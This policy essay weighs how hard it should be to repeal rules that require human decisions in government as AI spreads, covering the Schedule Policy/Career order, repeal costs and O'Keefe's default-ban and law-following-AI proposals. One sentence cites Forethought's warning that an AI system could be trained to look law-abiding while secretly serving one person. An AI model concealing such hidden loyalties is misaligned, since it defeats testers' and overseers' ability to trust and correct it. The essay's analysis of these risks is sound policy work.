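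The White House order *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* calls the power to remove such staff for misconduct or poor performance "essential to protecting democratic self-government by an elected President". It cites surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter thought they could remove a seriously poor performer. Scott Kupor, the director of the personnel office, told reporters that there are "zero loyalty tests in this" and that employees may hold any political views as long as they carry out lawful orders.

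This argument is reasonable for policy staff, because voters choose a president partly for his program, and an official who quietly stalls a lawful part of it overrules them. The order also says agencies will fill these posts on merit.

An official whose department fires her for saying an order is illegal can no longer appeal the dismissal. According to Defense One (2026), her whistleblower complaint would now go to her own agency's general counsel instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel. Everett Kelley, president of the largest federal employees' union, expects workers who used to report abuses to fear for their jobs.

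Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, examined the order's 229-page list of posts. About 97 percent are at or above the highest grade of the general pay scale, so the list probably includes few benefits officers. Many of the posts concern purchasing, personnel, budgets and legal advice. People in such jobs would buy the software, set the caseloads and tell the department whether it needs an officer's decision. The Department of Agriculture, with more than 74,000 employees, has only 81 posts on the list, while the White House budget office, which writes the government's AI rules, has 137 out of 518 employees.

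The administration first estimated that the list would cover 50,000 employees, so Bednar suspects that it chose a shorter list to improve its chances in court and will add to it later. Several unions and advocacy groups have sued. In the example with 1,000 officers, a longer list could reduce the share willing to refuse from 40 to 15 percent even if no one were dismissed.

### The case for easy repeal

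If a requirement that humans make government decisions is hard to remove, it gives unelected officials lasting influence. Voters may choose a government that promises faster or stricter payments, then find that it can't deliver either without the cooperation of staff it didn't choose. O'Keefe and colleagues grant that a president's ability to carry out his program has real benefits, and some of them want AI to have an expansive role in government.

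Officials also use their discretion badly, or follow bad orders. In 1960 Louisiana had its caseworkers remove about 23,000 children, most of them Black, from the welfare rolls under a rule about "suitable" homes. Rozenshtein concedes that software might treat like cases alike and make fewer mistakes, which could satisfy the constitutional guarantees of equal protection and due process better than people do.

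A durable requirement that humans make decisions becomes harmful once software makes fewer errors than officers do. Suppose an office decides 100,000 terminations a year, and officers get 8 percent wrong where software would get 4 percent wrong. The rule causes 4,000 extra errors a year. If removing it took a constitutional amendment and ten years, it would harm 40,000 families in that time. A rule that a legislature could repeal in one session would do far less harm.

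In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq goes further and doubts that people should have such a right. He considers whether it would make decisions more accurate, let people take part and hear reasons, ensure that the state treats them as individuals, or prevent harm to others. He concludes that none of these justifies a general right. Human decisions are also often inaccurate and hard to explain, and may give people no more of a hearing than a machine would. He instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which a court could enforce and which would address bias, privacy and fair procedure directly.

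Huq's argument is the more convincing one for calculating benefits, and it has become stronger as the software has improved. But he is mainly concerned with what people are owed in their own cases. Officials who can refuse orders also protect people who have no case, by making it harder for a government to use its machinery against opponents. A better-calibrated system doesn't provide that protection, because an executive could use an accurate system to target its critics. Somebody would also have to check the calibration, and that person would need access to the system and a job that doesn't depend on the result.

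How hard a requirement is to repeal should therefore depend on its purpose. If it exists to prevent errors, a legislature should be able to drop it as soon as software makes fewer errors than people do. A requirement that exists to keep a government from prosecuting or shooting people without human cooperation should be much harder to repeal, because better software makes that danger worse. The democratic argument also favors repeal by Congress over waiver by a department, since repeal takes a public vote of elected representatives.

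### Three designs meant to last

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe proposes that Congress ban AI by default in the government work most open to abuse and lift the ban for one system at a time. Candidates for the ban include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. To use AI in these areas, the president would send Congress a detailed plan with test results, safeguards and a list of permitted users. Congress would then negotiate changes and pass an ordinary law approving the system.

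Developers could also build government AI to follow the law and refuse illegal instructions. Or Congress could make violations a crime and let injured people sue for damages. The table compares what each design would block.

| Way of undoing the rule | Default ban | Law-following AI | Private suits and criminal penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Blocks the executive, not Congress | No | No |
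| Replacement by a weaker text | Blocks the executive, not Congress | No | No |
| Postponement | Blocks the executive, not Congress | No | No |
| Waiver | Yes, unless Congress grants a waiver power | Only if the waiver is unlawful | Only if the waiver is unlawful |
| Non-enforcement | No, without penalties or suits | Yes, while the system stays in use | Suits do; penalties need a willing prosecutor |
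| Weakening in practice | Only until Congress approves a system | Partly, if the law sets a measurable duty | Partly, if people can get the records |

The default ban's main advantage is that deadlock favors Congress instead of the president. A president who wants to use AI can veto an ordinary restriction and go ahead. Once a ban is in place, he needs a new law, and Congress can stop him by doing nothing. Rozenshtein's veto objection still applies to the bill that creates the ban, so Congress would have to pass it under a president who wanted something in return or didn't expect to need the AI himself.

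O'Keefe acknowledges the worry that a gridlocked Congress would deprive the government of useful tools. He would approve narrow AI systems and all testing in advance, and give Congress its own expert office to assess the rest. Both advance approvals could become loopholes. For example, an agency could run a "test" on half the country, and O'Keefe says testing needs to be defined carefully. Strong pressure from congressional deadlock might also lead to a broad waiver power like the one for the border wall. After *Slaughter*, his expert office looks more durable than the independent inspector general for AI that Rozenshtein suggests, because it would answer to Congress and a president couldn't fire its staff.

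The ban wouldn't help the family whose benefits stop. O'Keefe wants to exempt the work of many agencies, and welfare isn't among his candidates for coverage. That seems sensible, since Huq's argument is much stronger for welfare.

Law-following AI could replace some of the resistance that is lost with the officers. Payment software that blocked any attempt to stop a benefit without an officer's decision would hinder a minister acting unlawfully, however few officers remained, and threats of dismissal would not affect it. But the software would stop blocking as soon as the requirement was repealed or lawfully waived. The executive also chooses the software, and NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on military AI, already directs agencies to avoid suppliers who can block the use of their systems.

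O'Keefe, who helped develop the idea, says it can't be enough on its own. Law always has gaps, and a clever system will be good at finding them. Developers must also decide whose reading of the law the system follows, and if they choose the Justice Department's, the executive can change the system's behavior by issuing a legal opinion. Forethought adds that someone could train a system to appear law-abiding while it secretly serves one person, and that testers might not detect this.

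O'Keefe would punish federal employees who willfully break his ban and suppliers who willfully help them. His model is the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress hasn't provided. Apparently nobody has ever been convicted under its criminal provisions, yet agencies send staff home during shutdowns largely because of it. That is good evidence for Bradley and Morrison's view that officials obey laws that courts seldom enforce. Their obedience may depend on how easy a violation is to see, though, and an official's failure to read a file doesn't leave a clear record the way an unauthorized payment does.

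Criminal penalties are weaker when the president wants the law broken, because he supervises the prosecutors and can pardon anyone they convict. They still create some risk for subordinates. The usual time limit for prosecuting federal crimes is five years, longer than a presidential term, so the next administration could prosecute an official who wasn't pardoned.

Private suits don't need a prosecutor, and a president can't use a pardon to cancel the damages. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress should create a damages claim for people whose rights the government violates through AI, and whether those people could find out about the violation. The claim seems worth creating for the rule that a benefits officer must decide before a payment is stopped. Congress would have to waive the government's immunity from such suits. It could also set a fixed sum for each payment stopped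 without an officer's decision, so that a family wouldn't have to prove what an officer would have decided. If the department had to pay from its own budget, ignoring the rule in 400 cases a day would soon cost more than hiring officers.
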